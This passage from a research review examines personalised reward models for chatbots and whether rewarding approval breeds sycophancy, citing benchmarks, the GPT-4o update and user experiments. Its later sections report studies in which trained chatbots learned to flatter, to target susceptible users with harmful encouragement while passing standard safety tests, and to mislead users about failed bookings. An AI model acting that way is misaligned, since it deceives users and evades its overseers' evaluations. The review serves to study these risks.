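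The condition holds when users' weights vary in every direction that could change someone's best answer. The total shortfall of a simple method that always acts on its current estimates then stays below a fixed limit, however long the method runs. When the condition fails, the shortfall of every method in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions. The disagreement among users that harms a shared model therefore makes individual models easier to learn. The proof assumes that the set of users is fixed and that each user's best answer is clearly better than the next best.

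A model can also adapt to a new user without refitting, by inferring the person's tastes from choices placed in its prompt. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) proves that a simplified model of this kind can remain wrong about some users, however many choices it sees, because choice rates level off as preferences get stronger. Suppose two answers differ by one point on a single feature. A user who gives that feature a weight of 1 chooses the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time and the other 27%, a gap of 46 percentage points. With a weight of 4, the gap is 96 points, only about twice as large. A model that estimates weights by multiplying the gap by a fixed number, and gets the first user right, will estimate the second user's weight as 2.1 instead of 4.

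Sun and colleagues suggest also recording how long people take to choose, because this helps show how strong a preference is. But their proof covers a single-layer linear model. Barreto and colleagues' method uses logistic regression, which accounts for the levelling-off, so it doesn't have this problem.

### Results from real people's choices

Bose and colleagues compared a shared model with one that gives each person their own weights, using one simulated dataset and two real ones. In the first real dataset, Reddit, 40 workers chose between summaries of posts. In the second, PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated language models' answers. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data.

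| Data | Choices seen from each new user | Shared model | Personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, very different tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Simulated users, similar tastes | 9 | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Reddit, 100 choices from each training rater | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Reddit, 150 choices from each training rater | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The simulated results are high partly because each pair set a user's highest-scoring answer against the lowest-scoring one.

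The ten-point gain on PRISM is the best evidence for individual models, but it is surprisingly large given only about four choices per person. Two other personalised methods did worse than the shared model with the same new users. The method learns several reward functions from everyone, then weights them for each person, so some of the gain may come from better shared functions. Accuracy rose as new users supplied more choices, so at least part of the gain comes from personalisation. Giving new users the average weights would show how large that part is, but Bose and colleagues did not include this comparison.

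The Reddit results suggest that a shared model can catch up with a personal one when it has more data. When each training rater supplied 150 choices instead of 100, the shared model improved by 4.3 points and the personal one by only 0.5, so the gap shrank from 6.2 points to 2.4. Far more training data was available, since each rater had made about 4,000 choices.

Predicting old choices is also easier than producing an answer that someone likes. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether they could produce such answers with 28 volunteers, who each chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. The researchers used the first 15 choices to estimate each person's weights. In the other 15, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it adapted to those weights. The volunteers didn't know that the procedure had changed.

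Volunteers chose the adapted answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). This is good evidence that the whole procedure improved on GPT-4o's default answers, even though the features came from simulated users. It is weaker evidence for tailoring answers to each person, because no volunteer saw answers adapted to the group's average weights or to another volunteer's weights. If most volunteers liked shorter answers, for example, shortening every answer could have produced much of the gain.

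Shenfeld and colleagues compared their method with a shared reward model in simulations. On PRISM, their method's answers beat the default answers about 10 percentage points more often than the shared model's did. With simulated users who had strong opposite tastes, the gap was over 25 points. They also reduced the number of questions by showing each user the pair of answers for which the user's choice was hardest to predict. Fifteen such choices were as useful as more than 40 between random pairs.

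People can also describe what they want. PRISM participants had written their own instructions for a chatbot, and answers that followed these beat ordinary answers 61.9% of the time. Shenfeld and colleagues' method reached 76.7% after five choices per user. But a language model judged these comparisons and also supplied most of the PRISM choices, so the figures may not hold for the participants themselves.

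### When a shared model does as well

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets and found that the benefit of individual models depended mainly on how much the raters disagreed.

| Dataset | Source of the choices | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% opposed the majority | How often each rater agreed with the majority |
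|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Simulated users with opposite tastes | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | Eight reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| Reddit summaries | The five people who had made the most choices | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

Individual models helped most on P-SOUPS, whose creators built opposite preferences into it. On the Reddit data, the only one of the three datasets with real choices, nearly every method, including the shared model, performed about equally well. This fits the trend in Bose and colleagues' results, since Dong and colleagues used much more data from each rater.

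PersonalLLM used eight reward models to stand in for users. One of them agreed with the majority only 33% of the time, and the shared model predicted its choices badly. A separate model for that user fixed the problem. A method that combined everyone's data with personal information was up to 6% more accurate overall than separate models, but it only partly fixed the problem for this user.

The separate models were trained on more data than new users can supply. Dong and colleagues found that copying the reward model of the most similar existing user was barely better than using the shared one. Given 30 to 300 choices, a method trained to adapt from small samples was almost as accurate as fully trained separate models.

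Other comparisons also favour a shared model, or at least a shared starting point. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* cites a 2025 study by Rezk and colleagues in which shared models often matched or beat personalised ones, both at predicting choices and in the quality of the resulting answers. Kim (2026), in *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*, studied reward models for people whose data stay on their own devices. Adjusting one shared model for each user worked better than starting from several group models, provided there was enough adjustment.

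Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, reached a more favourable conclusion about groups. They divided 21 of the Reddit raters into two groups and trained a reward model for each. These models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices correctly, against 52.1% for a shared model. But all three were barely better than chance, while Bose and colleagues' shared model reached at least 60% on data from the same source. The three models are therefore too inaccurate to show whether the groups wanted different summaries.

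### Disagreement that may be noise

Two people with the same tastes can still disagree if one of them misreads an answer or has no strong view. Dong and colleagues define the "room for personalization" as the gap between how well a shared model predicts people's choices and how consistent each person's own choices are.

Suppose two raters have identical preferences and each picks the answer they really prefer 85% of the time. They will agree when both are right or both are wrong:

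0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745

So they will disagree on about a quarter of the pairs even though their tastes are the same. Each of them would also change about a quarter of their own answers if asked again. This suggests testing for real differences in taste by checking whether people agree with themselves more often than with each other.

The Reddit raters agreed with the majority 81% to 87% of the time. Five people with identical preferences would produce the same range if they all judged every pair and each misjudged 14% to 20% of them. The raters' agreement with the majority is therefore no evidence that their tastes differed, though it doesn't prove that their tastes were the same. Dong and colleagues could not measure how consistent the raters were because the data contain no repeated questions, but they think human consistency is unlikely to exceed 90%.

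Noise in people's choices also limits how accurate any model can be. If people choose the answer they prefer 85% of the time, a perfect model of their tastes will predict 85% of their choices. That limit is unknown for PRISM, so 71% accuracy could leave a little room for improvement or a lot. Simulated users who never contradict themselves make the limit 100%, so benchmarks that use them probably exaggerate how much an individual model can gain.

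### Losses in safety and reasoning

Training a reward model on one person's choices can make it better at predicting that person's preferences but worse at judging safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that developers had trained to recognise safe and well-reasoned answers, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on individual users' choices. On P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM, it became much better at predicting each user's preferences, but its scores on tests of safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%. On the Reddit data, where there was little to gain from personalising, these scores hardly changed.

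The losses are large enough to matter, but tailoring may not be the whole cause. Dong and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with the original. Fine-tuning a shared model on everyone's choices from the same datasets might also have weakened its judgement of safety. Comparing the tailored models with that shared model would separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of fine-tuning.

The design of the reward model could also limit the damage. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned the reward model itself for each user, whereas a system with fixed features changes only a few weights. Barreto and colleagues note that developers could add features for agreed standards such as safety and factual accuracy. If these features had the same large weight for everybody, users could change the style of answers without making unsafe answers score well. This could also limit sycophancy, which a reward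 fitted to one person's choices might encourage.

### Benchmarks from 2026

Newer tests show that general reward models predict poorly what suits a particular person. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was less than 76% accurate in each of the three subject areas, while guessing would be 50% accurate. Larger models were not reliably more accurate. A 7-billion-parameter version of the reward model InternLM2 beat the 20-billion version in all three areas.

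*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compares a personalised model with four general reward models at picking the best of 64 candidate texts, scored from 0 to 1 by overlap with a reference text. The personalised model won on all nine datasets, by between 0.010 and 0.048. On some datasets, the general models' picks scored lower than a single candidate generated without any selection. However, developers build general reward models to judge overall quality rather than to match someone's wording, so the comparison doesn't show how well a shared model trained for this task would have done.

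Newer personalised methods improve only modestly on earlier ones. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports average gains over the previous best personalised method of 2.77% for a smaller model and 1.99% for a larger one. The tests used PRISM and data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Adding more ratings from similar users did not always help.

Many of these experiments also rely on an AI judge to predict which answer a user would prefer. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* reports that reward models trained for this purpose reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalised answers, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The strongest AI judges, including GPT-5.4, did about as well. A method can therefore score much higher than its alternatives with an AI judge but make little difference to users.

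### A fairer test with real users

A better test would ask several hundred people to choose between the same pairs of answers, and repeat some pairs a week later. The repeats would show how consistent each person is, and the shared pairs would show how much people differ. Researchers would then train a shared model and an individual method on the same choices.

In the second stage, each person would compare three answers to each new question without knowing where they came from: one picked by the shared model, one picked using that person's own weights, and one picked using another participant's weights. If people liked the third answer as much as the second, the method would have improved the answers without fitting them to anyone. The researchers should also run the shared and individual models through the same safety and reasoning tests, and report results for the people who agree least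 with the majority as well as the average.

Such a trial is feasible. With 28 volunteers, Shenfeld and colleagues could estimate a win rate only to within about 10 percentage points. If other people vary as much as those volunteers did, a trial with about 210 people making 15 comparisons each would have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55% for individual models over the best shared one.

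## Whether rewarding a system for pleasing each person serves that person

A reward model can predict someone's choices perfectly and still lead to answers that harm them. Most people rate an answer as soon as they read it, before they know whether it is accurate or its advice works. A system that learns from their ratings can become sycophantic, telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

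Derek, one of the preschoolers described earlier, chose descriptive praise but learned words faster without it. That mattered little for him, but a similar mismatch could matter more when people ask an AI for relationship advice, as nearly half of American adults under 30 have done, according to figures cited in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

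### From approval to behaviour

Suppose someone shows a chatbot a business plan that leaves out most of the running costs. One reply points out the missing costs, and another calls the plan bold and suggests a name for the company. The user gives the second reply a thumbs-up, and training then makes replies like it more likely. After many rounds, the chatbot praises weak plans. This can happen without anyone intending it, and without the training program identifying flattery, because training reinforces replies that score well and flattery raises the score.

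Whether a tailored signal makes this worse depends on how many people share the weakness. The table gives invented ratings for an honest answer and one that encourages a bad habit.

| Users | Share of all users | Rating of the honest answer | Rating of the indulgent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most users | 98% | 8 | 3 |
| Susceptible users | 2% | 4 | 9 |
| Average | | 7.92 | 3.12 |

A shared reward model with no information about the user favours the honest answer by a wide margin, so the system learns to be honest with everybody. But a reward model fitted to one susceptible user favours the indulgent answer by 9 to 4. Averaging across users makes the shared model fit unusual people poorly, but in this case it protects susceptible users from a system that learns to indulge them.

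The same harm can occur without a separate reward model for each person. If a system learns from everyone's ratings but can recognise susceptible users from what they write, it gets the highest ratings by indulging them and being honest with the rest. This raises its average rating from 7.92 to 8.02. A developer could easily overlook such a small gain, although all of it comes from the users the system harms.

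Averaging does not protect against a weakness most people have. If 70% of users were susceptible, the indulgent answer would average 7.2 and the honest one 5.2. A shared signal would then teach the system to indulge everyone, while a tailored signal would at least teach it to answer the other 30% honestly.

### Training that singled out susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that produced this kind of targeting. The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. In one set of conversations, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. Most rewarded sound advice, but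 a minority rewarded encouragement. The background given to the chatbot portrayed most users as independent and the minority as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the background did not describe the susceptible users as gullible. The chatbot scored no worse than before training on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, because the general questions in those tests lack the cues that set off the harmful replies.

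Williams and colleagues argue that paid raters are harder to exploit than users. A model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. By the same reasoning, they expect that training a separate model for each user would make exploitation worse, but they did not test this.

The researchers built the susceptible users to reward harm, so their experiment shows that training can teach a system to find such people if they exist and reveal themselves, but not how many there are. Some real users are certainly at risk. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) reports that chatbots frequently reinforced delusional users' beliefs, but this is not evidence that the chatbots learned to do so from those users' approval.

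### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, about five months after Williams and colleagues published their warning, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version had learned partly from users' ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

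The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's account does not separate the effect of the ratings from those of the other changes.

OpenAI's checks before the launch had the same weakness as the new reward. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it, but a trial that measures approval cannot show that a model has become too good at winning it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because users had responded well.

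This was a failure of a shared signal. OpenAI pooled the ratings and gave everyone the same model. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, while the models did so about 87% of the time on average, a gap of 48 percentage points. The Decoder reports that the gap ranged from 38 points for the least sycophantic model to 55 for the most. The paper's summary gives the overall gap as "49% more often", which makes it sound smaller than it is, since 87% is more than twice 39%.

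However, these rates leave out replies that neither endorsed nor rejected the action. The typical model gave a clear verdict on only about 885 of the 3,027 requests. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict where most people thought they were at fault, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a supportive or critical chatbot. The table shows how much higher or lower the supported group scored, on scales from 1 to 7.

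| Outcome | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
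| Wish to return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

The experiments had no neutral group, so some of the difference may have arisen because criticism made people more apologetic, rather than because support made them less so. Cheng and colleagues report that people often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral comparison hard to set up. In the third experiment, some participants may also have been right about their own conflicts.

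People rated the supportive replies higher, although these replies left them less willing to make amends. The ratings matter more for the question of reward, because a system trained on such ratings would learn to give more support, whether it used everyone's ratings or one person's.

The wish to return also suggests that the user and the chatbot may reinforce each other's behaviour through approval. But by Skinner's test, the chatbot's support is a reinforcer only if people actually return more often, and Cheng and colleagues asked only about their intentions.

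### Differences in how people take praise

Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy's effects on trust and the wish to return did not differ significantly with any personal trait they measured. They conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. If so, sycophancy is closer to the hypothetical case in which 70% of users are susceptible than to the one in which 2% are, and averaging people's ratings won't prevent it.

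People differ in how much they enjoy a chatbot's praise. In *I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits*, Caddy (2026) describes finding the constant praise annoying and then meeting people who love it. A reward signal fitted to someone like Caddy would probably make a chatbot flatter less, while one fitted to an enthusiast would make it flatter more. Tailoring could therefore reduce flattery on average but increase it for the people who most need an honest answer.

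Flattery doesn't always get higher ratings either. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people chose between two answers. It calculated how often they preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Mistaken claims about morals or relationships |
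|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers, choosing as if they had made the request | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and often strongest where the user was right. On mistaken moral claims, however, the website's users strongly preferred agreement, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The collections differ in their questions and instructions as well as their raters, so the comparison isn't conclusive. But it is a reason for caution about tailored signals, because they have to come from the users themselves.

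### Memory and personal profiles

Chatbots can also adapt to a person without further training, by using past conversations or a stored profile. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 students. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by other Reddit users. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person had done wrong.

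| Model | Sycophantic replies with no information about the user | Change with past conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

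The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information in the profiles. Some of the effect may also come from long conversations of any kind. Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9 points, after artificial conversations that contained nothing about the user.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared the effect of a person's own profile with that of somebody else's. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a chatbot to agree with a particular fictional person. Across 14 models, putting that person's profile just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, while a different person's profile made little difference. Every model showed an increase, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini,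 so a developer can evidently build a model that uses a profile without becoming much more agreeable. When a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message, the average increase was only 2.4 points.

These figures come from messages written to provoke failures, so they do not show how often profiles mislead ordinary users. OpenAI reported in 2025 that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. Memory also creates a new way for an assistant to agree wrongly, which is to go along with a user who mentions a past event that is not in the assistant's memory. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether assistants do this.

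### Personalised reward or approval in general

None of these studies fitted a reward to one real person's approval and then measured whether that person was better or worse off. The table shows how close each came.

| Evidence | Did the study or update train a system on approval? | Did the system have information about each user? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | No | Only what the user wrote about the conflict |
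| GPT-4o update | Yes, on ratings pooled from many users | In some cases, through memory |
| Williams and colleagues | Yes, on ratings pooled from simulated users | Yes, in each user's background |
| Jain and colleagues | No | Yes, from real conversations and profiles |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, profile tests | No | Yes, from fictional profiles |

Most of the evidence is therefore about approval in general, and it counts against a shared reward signal based on approval as much as against a personalised one. The experiment by Williams and colleagues comes closest to testing personalised reward, but its users were simulated. The profile studies show that giving a system information about a user can make it agree with that user more, even when the user's approval played no part in training.

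Sycophancy is also not a reason to give everyone the same answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* pointed out that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference". Defenders of tailoring can accept that approval is a poor reward and look for a better one to personalise.

### Rewarding later outcomes

A developer could wait to see how the advice turns out. Someone who receives praise for a bad business plan may give the response a thumbs-up today and regret it in six months. Cheng and colleagues recommend that developers aim for long-term social outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction.

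Delaying the reward is not enough if it still depends on the user's opinion. In another experiment by Williams and colleagues, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it at first and rated the chatbot higher later in the conversation, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks to get more users to try it. A longer delay would expose some bad advice, but it would also give a system more time to change what the user thinks. If a chatbot convinces someone that a quarrel was all their friend's fault, that person may still be grateful for the advice a year later.

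Williams and colleagues also tried rewarding the chatbot for results over as many as ten steps. The chatbot was not much more harmful than with rewards over one or two steps, but they attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

The safest outcomes to reward are ones that don't depend on the user's opinion of the system. A tutoring system can be rewarded for the user's score on a test taken weeks later without the system's help. For advice about a quarrel, a developer could ask the other person whether things have improved, though few users would agree to that. Such outcomes also arrive late and have many causes, so each one is weak evidence about any single reply. As with the learners discussed earlier, a system that relied on these outcomes would need to pool results from many people.

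### Tailoring style but not facts

Another reply is to tailor only the style of answers and, as suggested earlier, give accuracy the same large weight in everyone's reward. One experiment by Cheng and colleagues, which varied both the tone and the verdict of a chatbot's answers, supports the idea that tone and content are separable. The verdict affected people's belief that they were right and their willingness to make amends, but a warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on either. A developer could therefore let users choose a warm tone without doing this kind of harm, but could not cure sycophancy by making a chatbot sound colder.

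Tone and content are harder to separate when a developer trains a model to be warm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues, which found that such training can make models less accurate and more sycophantic. Their own experiment suggests how. They asked an AI model to write marking instructions for 20 desirable qualities, such as empathy and social harmony, which they chose because these were likely to favour agreement. Its instructions for supportiveness were to reward replies that "validate their [the user's] views".

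They then trained one small model on each set of instructions and another on instructions that favoured the opposite quality. For all 20 qualities, the model trained to show the quality agreed inappropriately more often, though the average difference was modest (39.9% against 36.9%). For 20 qualities picked at random, the differences went in both directions. The problem therefore lies in how developers define a quality, and they could write instructions that reward a supportive tone and penalise agreement with a false claim.

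### Asking for considered preferences

People can also tell a system what they want on reflection, rather than leave it to infer this from their reactions. A novelist might write, "Tell me what is wrong with my chapters, even if I argue". The novelist may dislike the criticism, but the system would give the instruction more weight than that reaction.

Letting people ask for more criticism helps only those who want honesty and know they aren't getting it. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments in which participants saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. A user who mistakes agreement for objectivity has no reason to ask for more criticism.

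Users can also ask for less criticism. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested models with messages signalling that the user was or was not open to disagreement. Models given no user profile agreed inappropriately with 14% of the messages most open to disagreement and 34% of the least open. Personalised systems therefore need common limits on how far they follow users' stated wishes.

### Setting common limits

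Common limits, such as a shared standard of accuracy, are hard to enforce. Williams and colleagues used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which reduced harmful behaviour in some settings. But in one setting, where the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that kept failing, it learned to talk users out of travelling instead of claiming that the booking had succeeded, as it had done without the filter. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm.

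Developers can also change the input a model receives. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding a user's profile when the question calls for a factual correction. Fortune (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found chatbots less sycophantic when they first turned the user's statement into a question. For example, "My sister overreacted" would become "Did my sister overreact?" Developers can make both changes for every user and still let the system adapt its style.

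Any limit also needs to be tested separately on different kinds of user. If a chatbot misleads only the 2% of users who are susceptible, a reviewer would need to read about 150 randomly chosen conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one from that group. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would block a launch over behavioural problems even when users' ratings were good.

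### Separating the harm of approval from the harm of tailoring

An experiment could separate the two by training four versions of a writing coach that differ only in their reward. Each volunteer would draft essays and receive comments from one version for several months.

| Source of the reward | Shared by everyone | Fitted to each person |
|---|---|---|
| The writer's rating of the comments | Shared approval | Personal approval |
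| Independent markers' scores for the revised essay | Shared improvement | Personal improvement |

At the end, everyone would write an essay without help, and new markers who didn't know which group each writer was in would score it. If both approval groups did equally badly, the problem would be rewarding approval, not tailoring the reward. If the personal approval group did worse than the shared approval group, tailoring would have added to the harm. The personal improvement group might do best, which would support tailoring with a better reward than approval.

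Comparing group averages could miss harm to a small minority. Suppose personal approval lowers the final scores of 2% of people by one standard deviation and doesn't affect anyone else. The averages would then differ by only 0.02 standard deviations, and the researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they tested only susceptible people, they would need about 17 per group. They should therefore look for these people before the trial, for example by asking volunteers to rate honest and flattering comments on a practice essay. They would need to screen about 3,400 volunteers to fill all four groups.

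A writing coach is a suitable test case because bad comments on an essay do little lasting damage. Researchers could not ethically train a chatbot on the approval of real people who want encouragement to take drugs. They would have to study such cases using simulated users and records of what deployed chatbots have already told people at risk.
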